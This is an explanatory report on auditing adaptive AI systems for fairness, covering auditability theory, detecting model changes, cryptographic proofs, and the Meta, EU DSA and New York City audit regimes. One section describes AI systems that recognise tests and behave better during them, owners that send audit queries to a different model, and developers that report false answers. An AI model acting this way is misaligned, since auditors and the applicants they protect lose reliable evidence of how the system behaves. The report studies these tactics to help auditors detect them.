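In Ajarra and Basu's *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (May 2026), the owner tells the auditor which models it might use in future, called the strategic class. The auditor then works out which of them would keep the audited gap about the same, called the prospect class.

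Suppose a lender now uses a cut-off of 620 and declares that it may switch to any of four others. The approval rates in this example are invented.

| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points | Within 2 points of the current gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 62% | 55% | 7 | No |
| 600 | 56% | 47% | 9 | Yes |
| 620 (current) | 50% | 40% | 10 | Yes |
| 640 | 43% | 32% | 11 | Yes |
| 660 | 35% | 21% | 14 | No |

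With a tolerance of 2 points, the prospect class consists of the cut-offs 600, 620 and 640. The lender could switch between them without a new audit, as long as its applicants stayed the same.

A class is weakly auditable if an auditor can use a finite sample to find one model in it whose gap is as close to the current gap as the class allows, within any chosen tolerance and with any chosen confidence. Here, naming the 620 cut-off would be enough. A class is strongly auditable if the auditor can find the whole prospect class, which means listing every model that preserves the gap and no others. Here, the auditor would have to name all three cut-offs that preserve the gap and neither of the other two.

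The method checks whether the gap stays the same, not whether it is acceptable. If a 10-point gap is unlawful, all three permitted cut-offs preserve it, while the list excludes 580, which would reduce it. An auditor using this method for a real lender should instead permit any update that keeps the gap below a justified limit.

#### How many decisions the auditor needs

Ajarra and Basu prove that every finite class is both weakly and strongly auditable. For a weak audit, the necessary sample is of the order of

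(18 / ε²) × ln(8 × number of models / δ)

where ε is the tolerance and δ the accepted chance of error. For five cut-offs, a tolerance of 2 points and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 300,000 decisions. The number of models matters much less than the tolerance, so declaring 500 cut-offs instead of five would increase the sample by only about 70%.

The formula applies to any model and population, so it overstates the sample needed for this lender. With scores from about 8,300 applicants in each group, an auditor could be 95% confident of estimating all five gaps to within 2 points.

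Most types of model allow infinitely many versions, so the auditor needs another way to measure how flexible a class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible combination of decisions. For example, models that approve everyone on one side of a straight line on a chart have a VC dimension of 3. They can produce all eight combinations for three suitably placed applicants.

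An auditor interested only in approval gaps doesn't need to distinguish all eight combinations of decisions. Suppose two of the three applicants belong to group A and one to group B. Approving only one applicant from A gives a 50-point gap whichever one it is, and approving everyone gives the same zero gap as approving no one. The eight combinations therefore produce only five different gaps. Ajarra and Basu's SP (statistical parity) dimension leaves out the duplicates, so in this example it counts five patterns and equals log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

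A class of models is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and the sample must grow at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε². The SP dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, so by this measure auditing the gap is no harder than learning the model. It is often not much easier either, because the two tasks need similar sample sizes, apart from constant factors.

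Classes with an infinite VC dimension are not auditable in either sense. Ajarra and Basu consider this a theoretical limit, because real models have finitely many parameters. But an audit of a real model could still require an impractical number of decisions. If a neural network had an SP dimension of a million, a tolerance of 2 points would require around 2.5 billion decisions, ignoring constant factors.

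Strong audits of infinite classes are harder still, because the auditor cannot list every model. Ajarra and Basu instead draw models at random from the class and estimate what share of them preserve the gap. In the lender's example, this share is 60%. For an infinite class, the share depends on how the auditor draws the models, which Ajarra and Basu describe as a largely arbitrary choice.

They tested this approach on criminal-justice and student data, using a logistic regression model that the owner planned to replace with a neural network or a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). With 1,000 samples, their estimates of the share of models that preserved the gap were off by at most half a percentage point. Their estimates of the gap itself were off by 2.3 points for the criminal-justice data and 0.8 points for the student data. An error of 2.3 points would exceed the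 2-point tolerance in the lender's example.

### Checking whether the model has changed

A list of permitted updates is useful only if the auditor can tell which model is running. An auditor with access to the model's file can compare its hash with the one recorded during the audit. But many lenders and agent developers use a language model that another company hosts, and can only send it requests and read the replies.

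*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test for whether a service matches a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The test needs several replies to each prompt because a model's replies to the same prompt vary.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer access to well-known models. It also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic replies. On maths and science questions, one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave replies that differed significantly from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service runs the right model, because the test covers only the prompts used.

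Frequent checks need to be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. In laboratory tests, a request with one token of input and one of output was enough to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Earlier methods cost so much that outsiders mostly left these services unmonitored, even though providers typically promise to keep some versions fixed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for users who have no special access to the model. They record its behaviour once and later run a cheaper test for changes.

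These tests detect changes of any kind, including harmless ones. For example, moving a model to new hardware might slightly alter its log probabilities without changing any loan decision. But a test of only an agent's language model will miss changes in the agent's memory.

If a system retrains every night, an auditor learns nothing new by detecting a change each morning. Tests that detect change are more useful for checking the owner's account of its updates. If a lender says that it retrained on the first of the month and a test finds another change on the tenth, the auditor can ask the lender to explain the second change.

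Identical answers are weaker evidence that two models are the same than different answers are that they differ, because two different models can agree on every case in a sample. Ceross and Zhu therefore insist that an auditor treat two models as identical only on the basis of model records. If two models agree on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident only that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of all applicants. If all the disagreements concerned a group that made up a tenth of applicants, they could change that group's approval rate by up to about 3 points.

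### Proving a fairness limit without revealing the model

Companies often refuse to show auditors their models because competitors could copy them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. The owner then generates a proof that a model with those parameters meets a stated fairness limit. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the parameters. If the owner changes the model, the changed model needs a new commitment and proof.

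Proving every step of the model's calculations on a test dataset is the simplest approach, but it is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) avoids this by measuring fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. In a linear scoring model, for example, the gap between two groups' average scores depends only on the model's weights and the groups' average inputs, so there is no need to score each applicant. For neural networks, the calculation uses measures such as the spectral norm, which bounds how much one layer can magnify a difference between inputs.

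This made proofs 3 to 1,789 times faster to produce, depending on the model and dataset. A proof for the largest model, which had 47 million parameters, took 343 seconds. That is fast enough for a lender that retrains every night, but not for a system that updates after every case. The model is also small by current standards. Even the small language model in which Proskurina and colleagues tracked growing bias has about ten times as many parameters.

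A proof about a committed model doesn't by itself show that the company uses that model for its decisions. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) found in *AudiFair* that earlier schemes either overlook ways for a dishonest company to pass or require continuous auditing with real users. Their scheme keeps the model private and is designed to detect any company that tries to pass with a non-compliant model.

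Cryptography also can't determine which fairness measure or population to use. If the summary information describes last year's applicants, a valid proof may provide little evidence about fairness to this year's applicants.

### Applying the verdict to a different population

Changes in the applicants can overturn the verdict on even a frozen model, but the auditor can sometimes say in advance how much change is too much. The lender's original model from earlier examples approves 60% of salaried applicants and 30% of the self-employed, so

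approval gap = 30 points × (salaried share of A − salaried share of B)

The shares were two thirds and one third at the start, which gives the 10-point gap. If the limit is 13 points, the model passes as long as the two shares differ by less than about 43 percentage points. In the four-quarter example, they differed by 40 points in the third quarter and 47 in the fourth, so the verdict would have lapsed in the fourth quarter even if the lender had never retrained the model.

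The lender can easily check the condition because it needs to know only its applicants' job types and groups. But the condition assumes that the model still approves the same share of people with each job type, which may not be true after an update or if salaried applicants in one group start to earn less.

Researchers are looking for more general conditions. Ceross and Zhu cite work by Liu, Cao and Shen (2026) that examines which population shifts leave a third-party auditor's conclusion consistent with what happens in deployment. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the largest gap possible in any population within a set Wasserstein distance of the audit sample. This distance measures how much one would have to alter the people in one population to make it match another.

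The paper tested the method on home-equity loan data. It drew 1,000 records, trained a model on them and calculated the worst-case gap, then repeated these steps 10,000 times. The worst-case figure was usually higher than the true gap, as a safety limit should be. Its usefulness depends on the chosen distance. If the distance is too small, real changes in the population will exceed it, and if it is too large, almost every system will fail.

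The limit may also need to change with the population. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) considers systems whose decisions depend partly on where people live. The gap between groups that a fair system would produce then depends on how closely group membership is linked to location, so a fixed limit can be too strict in one city and too lenient in another. The paper recommends first stating which differences between places count as legitimate, then calculating a benchmark for each audited population, and only then looking at outcomes.

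### When a system or its owner behaves differently under audit

Everything so far assumes that the auditor sees the system's normal behaviour. But an owner may direct audit queries to a different model, and an advanced AI system may recognise a test and behave better during it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect:

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of test cases recognised × improvement on those cases)

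If a system wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and halves its error rate on them, the auditor will measure a rate of 6%. A larger sample would not correct this underestimate.

The paper's remedy is to draw the sample secretly from real traffic. Suppose the auditor expects 10,000 loan applications. Before the first one arrives, the auditor picks 500 positions at random and publishes a commitment that fixes the list without revealing it. After the lender decides the applications, the auditor examines those 500 cases and reveals the list. The system can't single out the audited cases because they are ordinary applications, and the auditor can't replace cases after seeing the results. This works only if someone can judge the decisions afterwards and the system can't observe the review. A lender could still behave better throughout a known audit period,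 so the auditor should also sample at times the lender can't predict.

Letting the owner choose the sample is especially risky. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can select records that look representative and meet a fairness limit even when its full dataset fails that limit. The paper found that larger samples are the most effective protection and advises auditors to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more records.

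A second source of evidence can also reveal manipulation. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a method in which the auditor compares answers from an audit interface with records of the company's real behaviour. For a lender, these records could be decision letters collected from applicants. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, provided the auditor knows how often they would differ if the company were honest.

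#### Looking inside the model

Access to a model's internal calculations can help when the auditor suspects the developer of reporting false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers. In half the cases, the simulated developer reported the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking equally confident.

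The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors with access only to the decisions scored about 0.50, however many answers they had. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by a further 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. Detection improved with access but remained far from reliable on average.

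An auditor may also want to ask a language-model agent why it rejected someone. Goyal and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify lies by four language models. Detectors with full internal access and the most training data averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. More access sometimes made detectors worse at identifying new kinds, probably because they had learned details specific to the first kind. An auditor should therefore not assume that an agent's explanation is true because such a detector finds no lie.

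### How much access the auditor needs

Internal access helps little in measuring a gap, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, with 1,650 small classifiers, more queries reduced the average error of the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points if the detector was reasonably large. Access to internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

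An auditor who sees a system's scores as well as its decisions can need fewer queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports large reductions in some audits of approval gaps, but an auditor who uses scores is testing a substitute for the gap in decisions. Two groups can have similar average scores and different approval rates if more people in one group fall just below the cut-off. When the true gap was close to the limit, audits often needed many queries or ended without a verdict.

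Decision logs record how the system treats real applicants, but they raise privacy problems. According to *Access Denied* (2025), auditors can work reliably with totals after the owner adds random noise to protect individuals, although they lose detail about smaller groups. The paper also found that independent auditors still struggle to get enough data for even basic comparisons between groups.

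The table compares what each level of access makes possible. Internal access here means the model's files and calculations, without the decision logs.

| Task | Queries only | Decision logs | Internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the current gap | Works for cases the auditor supplies | Works for real applicants whose groups are known | Adds little |
| Limit manipulation after the audit | Fixes answers only on audited cases | Shows whether later decisions follow the same pattern | Lets the auditor record the exact model |
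| Identify updates that preserve the gap | Measures the current model, but the owner must supply the alternatives | Provides real applicants for testing the alternatives | Lets the auditor run the alternatives directly |
| Detect a change of model | Allows statistical tests | Shows recorded versions, if the records are honest | Allows direct comparison of files |
| Check a cryptographic fairness proof | Can compare some answers with the committed model if the owner proves them | Helps link the proof to real decisions | Unnecessary for the auditor |
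| Apply the verdict to new applicants | Requires separate population data | Shows how the applicants have changed | Helps predict how the model will respond |

A short visit with internal access can't replace continuing access to decisions. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside review that followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The review concerned security. Similar terms would work even less well for a bias audit of an adaptive lending system, because the auditor would need decisions from before and after several updates, and the system might not be updated during a six-day visit.

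## What have independent audits of adaptive systems achieved so far?

Three audit regimes for systems that keep changing have run long enough to judge. They cover Meta's delivery of housing ads in the United States, the recommender systems of very large platforms in the EU, and hiring software in New York City. Only the regime covering Meta has measurably reduced a disparity.

### Meta's ad delivery

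An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Facebook's software then selects which of those users see it. The software favours users it predicts will respond, and it learns from how users reacted to earlier ads. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether this second step could skew an audience that the advertiser had chosen neutrally. Without inside access, they bought hundreds of ads as ordinary customers, for a little over $8,500, and read the delivery statistics that Facebook gives every advertiser. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so they built their audiences from voter records so that a viewer's location indicated race.

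The main test used ads for eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitor jobs reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain the difference, because all the job ads ran at the same time with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Audiences for housing ads also varied, from 51% Black for cheap houses to over 72% Black for luxury rentals.

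Another experiment traced part of the skew to Facebook's automatic classification of images, which happens before any feedback on the ad itself. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square but software could still read the image. When the ads were targeted at the whole US audience, men made up about 60% of those shown the "male" images and about 45% of those shown the "female" ones. Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions could not explain the difference. Budget also affected who saw an ad, because women cost more to reach. For identical ads, the audience was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% on a high one.

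Ali and colleagues measured only their own ads, not job ads in general, and did not call every skew discrimination. But an advertiser who had done nothing wrong could still have a job ad that few women saw.

#### The settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the Fair Housing Act and settled on the same day. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under that law, and to build a system to reduce skew in housing ads. If the government found the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the case would go to court, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. Meta called the system the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

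The VRS compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by the number of ads seen. The actual audience consists of those who were shown this particular ad. "Variance" here has a special meaning:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the eligible audience − its share of the ad's views|

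If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and the ad's views split 60% to 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. That is the share of views that would have to move from one group to the other to restore the balance.

The correction happens in the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

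total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Meta usually sets the bid for the advertiser, and the VRS multiplies it up or down. For example, an ad with a bid of 5, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05 (invented figures) has a total value of 0.15 and loses to a rival at 0.18. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the ad's total value rises to 0.20 and it wins. As the ad runs, the system measures the variance again and adjusts later bids.

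Meta describes this as offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learned from past records which adjustments reduce variance. The model receives a compressed summary of the user and the latest overall measurement, to which Meta adds random noise for privacy. It does not receive the individual user's race or sex. For the measurement, Meta uses users' self-reported sex and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, the method that US regulators have used for lending.

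#### The targets and the results

The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court in January 2023 that the two sides had agreed on targets, which rose in three stages that year. Each target is the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 views, which were the vast majority. The last column comes from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by Guidehouse, the consultancy acting as outside reviewer.

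| Ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 views. Ads with fewer views are harder to keep within a limit, partly because of chance. If each view went at random to a man or a woman, an ad with 300 views would exceed a variance of 5% about 7% of the time, and one with 1,000 views almost never would.

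These limits are loose by some standards. An ad that reaches 60% men and 40% women from an evenly split audience passes the 10% test, although its impact ratio is only 0.67. The remaining ads have no limit. In summer 2024, 14.5% of the larger housing ads exceeded a 10% variance by race, and the targets would have allowed any of them to reach only one group. The measure also doesn't record the direction of the variance, so the published percentages don't show which group tended to be under-represented.

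The arrangement suited a system that changes continually, because Guidehouse assessed how every qualifying housing ad had been delivered over four months, regardless of which version of the software had placed it. Meta could retrain the software as often as it wanted without making the evidence obsolete.

#### What the reviewer could see

Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse the following data for each housing ad: the total ad views each group in the eligible audience had received, each group's total views of that particular ad, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the results and found no difference from Meta's on any target.

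That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both calculations started from Meta's totals. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer, Guidehouse, ran no test ads and had little means of checking those totals. But Guidehouse also built an artificial dataset covering ten days of housing ads and used it to examine how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added noise.

This revealed several weak points. The results were sensitive to Meta's rule of assigning people to a race when the estimated probability reached 50%. Some samples of the eligible audience were smaller than Meta requested, and the calculation left out some views because Meta did not know the user's sex or location. Guidehouse concluded that the problems it found in the live data could not have changed the verdict, because their greatest combined effect was smaller than the margin by which Meta beat its targets.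 It accepted the 50% rule as standard practice.

#### What outsiders found

Imana and colleagues ran the experiment that the reviewer had not run. They placed each ad twice, once with a housing label, which switches the VRS on, and once without it. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they used ads for other things, such as hair products, golf and universities. They tested each of six ads for both race and sex, using three audiences for each test, which made 36 pairs.

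Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Skew by sex was already small in most pairs, so there was less to correct. As outsiders, the researchers could not see the true eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the VRS ads. The test therefore shows only that the VRS gives very different ads a more similar mix of viewers. Checking whether that mix matches the eligible audience would require Meta's data.

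In exchange for this improvement, ads under the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six pairs for the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less often. Philosophers call this kind of equality levelling down, and it does little to help someone looking for a flat. The settlement did not prevent such outcomes, because its targets covered only the proportions of the audience, and Guidehouse received no information on costs.

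Imana and colleagues found two more gaps in the targets:

- They count views, not people. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman has a variance of zero.
- They count ads equally, whatever their size. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving its largest ads uncorrected. In a sample of political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% of ads accounted for 79% of all views.

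The researchers do not claim that Meta did either of these things on purpose. The second would have been easy to check, because Guidehouse had the number of views for every ad. In its explainer *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025), the US civil-rights group Upturn calls the shortcomings that this study identified "structural deficiencies".

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where it seems to have had much less effect. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. The audience was 43% to 44% Black when the ad was labelled as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, which is close to the 60% to 65% it reached with no correction. The test involved one ad and three audiences, so it is weak evidence about job ads in general. But the difference fits Meta's incentives, since the company had agreed to targets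 and outside review only for housing.

The VRS also applies only to Meta, and Google had no equivalent. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency whose Google ads offered help to people starting businesses, and found that Google had consistently shown the ads more to men. The researchers reduced this skew by splitting the agency's budget between campaigns that used Google's labels for men and women, without excluding people whose sex Google did not know. Imana and colleagues had found that splitting budgets also worked better than the VRS on Meta, reaching more people in every group at a lower cost.

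#### After the settlement

Meta's obligation to meet the targets and submit to review ended with the settlement's term on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS on housing ads. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' web pages, shows that Meta still had a special category for housing, job and financial ads in August 2026. But that category also limits how advertisers can target people, so its continued use does not show how Meta delivers the ads.

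Public oversight had declined earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page lists five reviewer reports, the last of which Guidehouse revised in December 2024, and the department last updated the page in January 2025. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* covers the case up to November 2025 but has no entry after January 2023, so neither side seems to have taken a dispute to the judge since then. In April 2025 the president ordered all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group (Federal Register, 2025). The government had also accused Meta of intentional discrimination, but a measured skew in ad delivery is mainly evidence of disparate impact. A second federal case of this kind is therefore less likely than it was in 2022.

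### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Ombudsman explains that they must assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights, and that an independent organisation must audit their compliance at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The Act gives the auditor a right of access to all relevant data and the platform's premises, which is far more access than Guidehouse had. It also bars firms from auditing a platform if they have recently sold it other services on the same matters.

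For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the Commission's detailed rules for these audits, auditors are expected to run tests as well as review documents, and the tests can include experiments on algorithmic systems. After a negative conclusion, the platform has a month to say in writing how it will respond, and may decline a recommendation if it gives reasons. Only the Commission can impose a fine, through its own investigation.

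#### What the audits say about recommenders

Two of the Act's duties deal directly with recommender systems. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions the main factors that determine what people see, and it must offer at least one version of the recommender that does not rely on profiling. Neither duty involves comparing groups of people, so a recommender that showed posts about well-paid jobs mostly to men could satisfy both. The audit addresses bias only through the yearly risk assessment, which must cover fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The auditor judges whether the platform assessed and reduced that risk properly, but the Act sets no threshold for how large a disparity between groups would count as a failure.

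In the first round of Digital Services Act audits, in 2024, auditors examined 19 services, and almost every report contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The second-round reports came out in late November and early December 2025, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares those on 21 platforms and two search engines. Auditors do find fault with the platforms, but each report covers dozens of duties, and a negative conclusion may concern a complaints form rather than the recommender.

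Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined selected audit reports on recommender transparency, the ban on profiling minors for ads, and limits on ads that use sensitive data. They criticise the auditors' methods as inconsistent and technically shallow where AI systems are involved. They also write that "little is known about current auditing practices". It is therefore hard to say how much weight even a positive conclusion about a recommender deserves.

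#### Changes during the year

A large platform may change its recommender many times in the year that an audit covers. To deal with this, the Act requires the platform to assess its risks not only every year but also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. An auditor can check whether the platform did so, and whether its engineers test and record smaller changes, without examining every version.

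This kind of process audit goes out of date more slowly than an audit of a single version. But the platform decides which changes are critical, and changes that look unimportant can also cause harm. The emergency-department update that added lab results would probably have counted as a routine improvement. Gradual drift through a feedback loop involves no launch. An auditor could look for such drift by comparing outcomes across the year, as Guidehouse did with housing ads. The Act does not specifically require this, and audit practice is too poorly documented to tell how often auditors do it.

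#### When the platform picks its auditor

The best-known dispute about auditor independence concerns X, formerly Twitter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and some of its negative findings concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired BDO for the next round. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X should have carried out FTI's recommendations instead of changing auditors.

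Changing auditors is legal, and it doesn't prove that the second firm was more lenient. But every auditor can now see that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. A change also interrupts the record, because if two firms use different methods and reach different conclusions about a recommender that changed between audits, nobody can tell whether the recommender improved.

The heavier consequences have come from the Commission. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, it fined the shopping platform AliExpress €550 million, partly for not properly assessing how its recommender and advertising systems helped illegal products to spread. That case concerned illegal goods, however, and neither round of audits has produced a measured reduction in bias between groups.

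### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance*, a study of the law's first months, calls it the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool. The employer or vendor supplies the data, which normally come from past hiring decisions but can be test data if there are too few past decisions.

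The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The baseline is the group the tool selects most often. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer then publishes a summary.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected candidate sue under other laws. The city can fine employers for having no audit or not publishing one, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

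The audits also do not cover every kind of bias. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Audits under Local Law 144 do not compare age groups, so they would have missed this.

#### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices telling candidates about the hiring tool.

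These are not quite compliance rates, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its recruiters have the final say. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which is what the study's title refers to. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published ratios probably look better than the full set would.

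In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's enforcement agency had found one. The agency has since promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If it does, more employers will publish audits, but the content of those audits will stay the same.

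#### Why a yearly ratio misses monthly retraining

Suppose a screening tool retrains every month, and equal numbers of people apply each month. It selects 40% of group A throughout the year, but its selection rate for group B starts at 38% in January and falls by one percentage point with each retraining.

| | January | June | December | Whole year together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
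| Selected in B | 38% | 33% | 27% | 32.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

An employer that had the tool audited on January's decisions can display a ratio of 0.95 until the following January, by which time the true ratio has fallen below 0.7. The next audit will probably combine the whole year's decisions and report 0.81, although the tool's ratio had already dropped below that level in the summer. Candidates would then see that figure for another year.

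Combining the data can also hide bias completely. If the tool selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B for six months, and a retraining then swaps the rates for the next six, the ratio for the year is 1, although each group was at a disadvantage for half the year.

The law does not require a new audit when a tool is updated. The published summary must state when the employer began using the tool, but it need not state when the tool was last retrained. Readers therefore can't tell whether the audited version is still in use.

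### What the three cases show about frequency, access and consequences

| | Meta's housing ads | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | A consultancy that Meta proposed and paid, with government consent | A firm that the platform chooses and pays | An independent auditor for the employer or vendor |
| Access | Totals for each ad, supplied by Meta | Legal right to relevant data and premises | Hiring data from the employer or vendor, or test data |
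| What it measures | Skew by sex and estimated race | Compliance with each duty | Impact ratios by sex and race |
| How often | Every four months | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| After a failure | Enforcement through the court | A written response, with fines only after a separate investigation | Small fines for a missing audit, none for a low ratio |
| What changed | Less skew in housing ads, at a higher cost | Many negative findings, but no measured effect on bias | Few published audits, and a promise of better enforcement |

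The coverage of the Meta reviews may have mattered more than their frequency, although they happened three times as often as the other audits. Guidehouse received figures for every housing ad above a minimum size, so Meta could not improve its results by behaving well on the day of a test. But Guidehouse saw only four-month totals, in which a bad fortnight could go unnoticed. The day-to-day correction came from the VRS, which Meta itself operated.

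Auditors under the Digital Services Act have the broadest access rights but have produced the least information about disparities, because nobody requires them to measure any. Imana and colleagues had no such rights, yet they found the effect on costs and the weak results for job ads, because anyone can buy an ad. It is harder for an outsider to submit a thousand loan applications to a bank or a thousand candidates to an employer, so an auditor's legal rights matter more for those systems.

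Meta met a numerical target for housing ads when it faced a deadline and the threat of a trial. For job ads, where it had volunteered to act without any of these pressures, the correction was barely visible. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the three cases, since the company and the technology were the same. However, it rests on a single test ad, and job ads may differ from housing ads in ways the researchers could not see. Meta also followed the wording of the targets closely. The skew measured under the settlement fell, but so did the number of people who saw the ads, which the settlement did not measure.

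## How can a third-party audit of a continuously learning system be structured?

Ajarra and Basu note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. In that time, a lender that retrains every month will have replaced its model several times, so the auditor cannot repeat the full audit for each version. The auditor and the lender can instead agree in advance what the auditor will examine, what counts as a failure, which events require a new check and when the verdict expires.

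### One version, the update process, or both

An auditor can examine a single version of the system or the update process, which includes the data used for retraining, the tests a new version must pass and who can block its release. A process audit stays current longer than an audit of one version, but it can miss a gap that the lender's tests don't measure.

Combining the two is better. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a certification scheme in Malta that does something similar. A system's first audit normally checks that it functions correctly. Later audits use data from live operation to renew that assurance for a stated period.

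An auditor can also test the update process directly. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists scheduled challenges separately from calendar reviews, continuous monitoring and reassessments after particular events. To challenge the lender's process, the auditor could deliberately alter a model to penalise self-employed applicants and submit it to the lender's release checks as an ordinary update. If the checks let it through, the auditor can't rely on them for real updates, even if the written procedure looks good.

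### Agreeing the terms in advance

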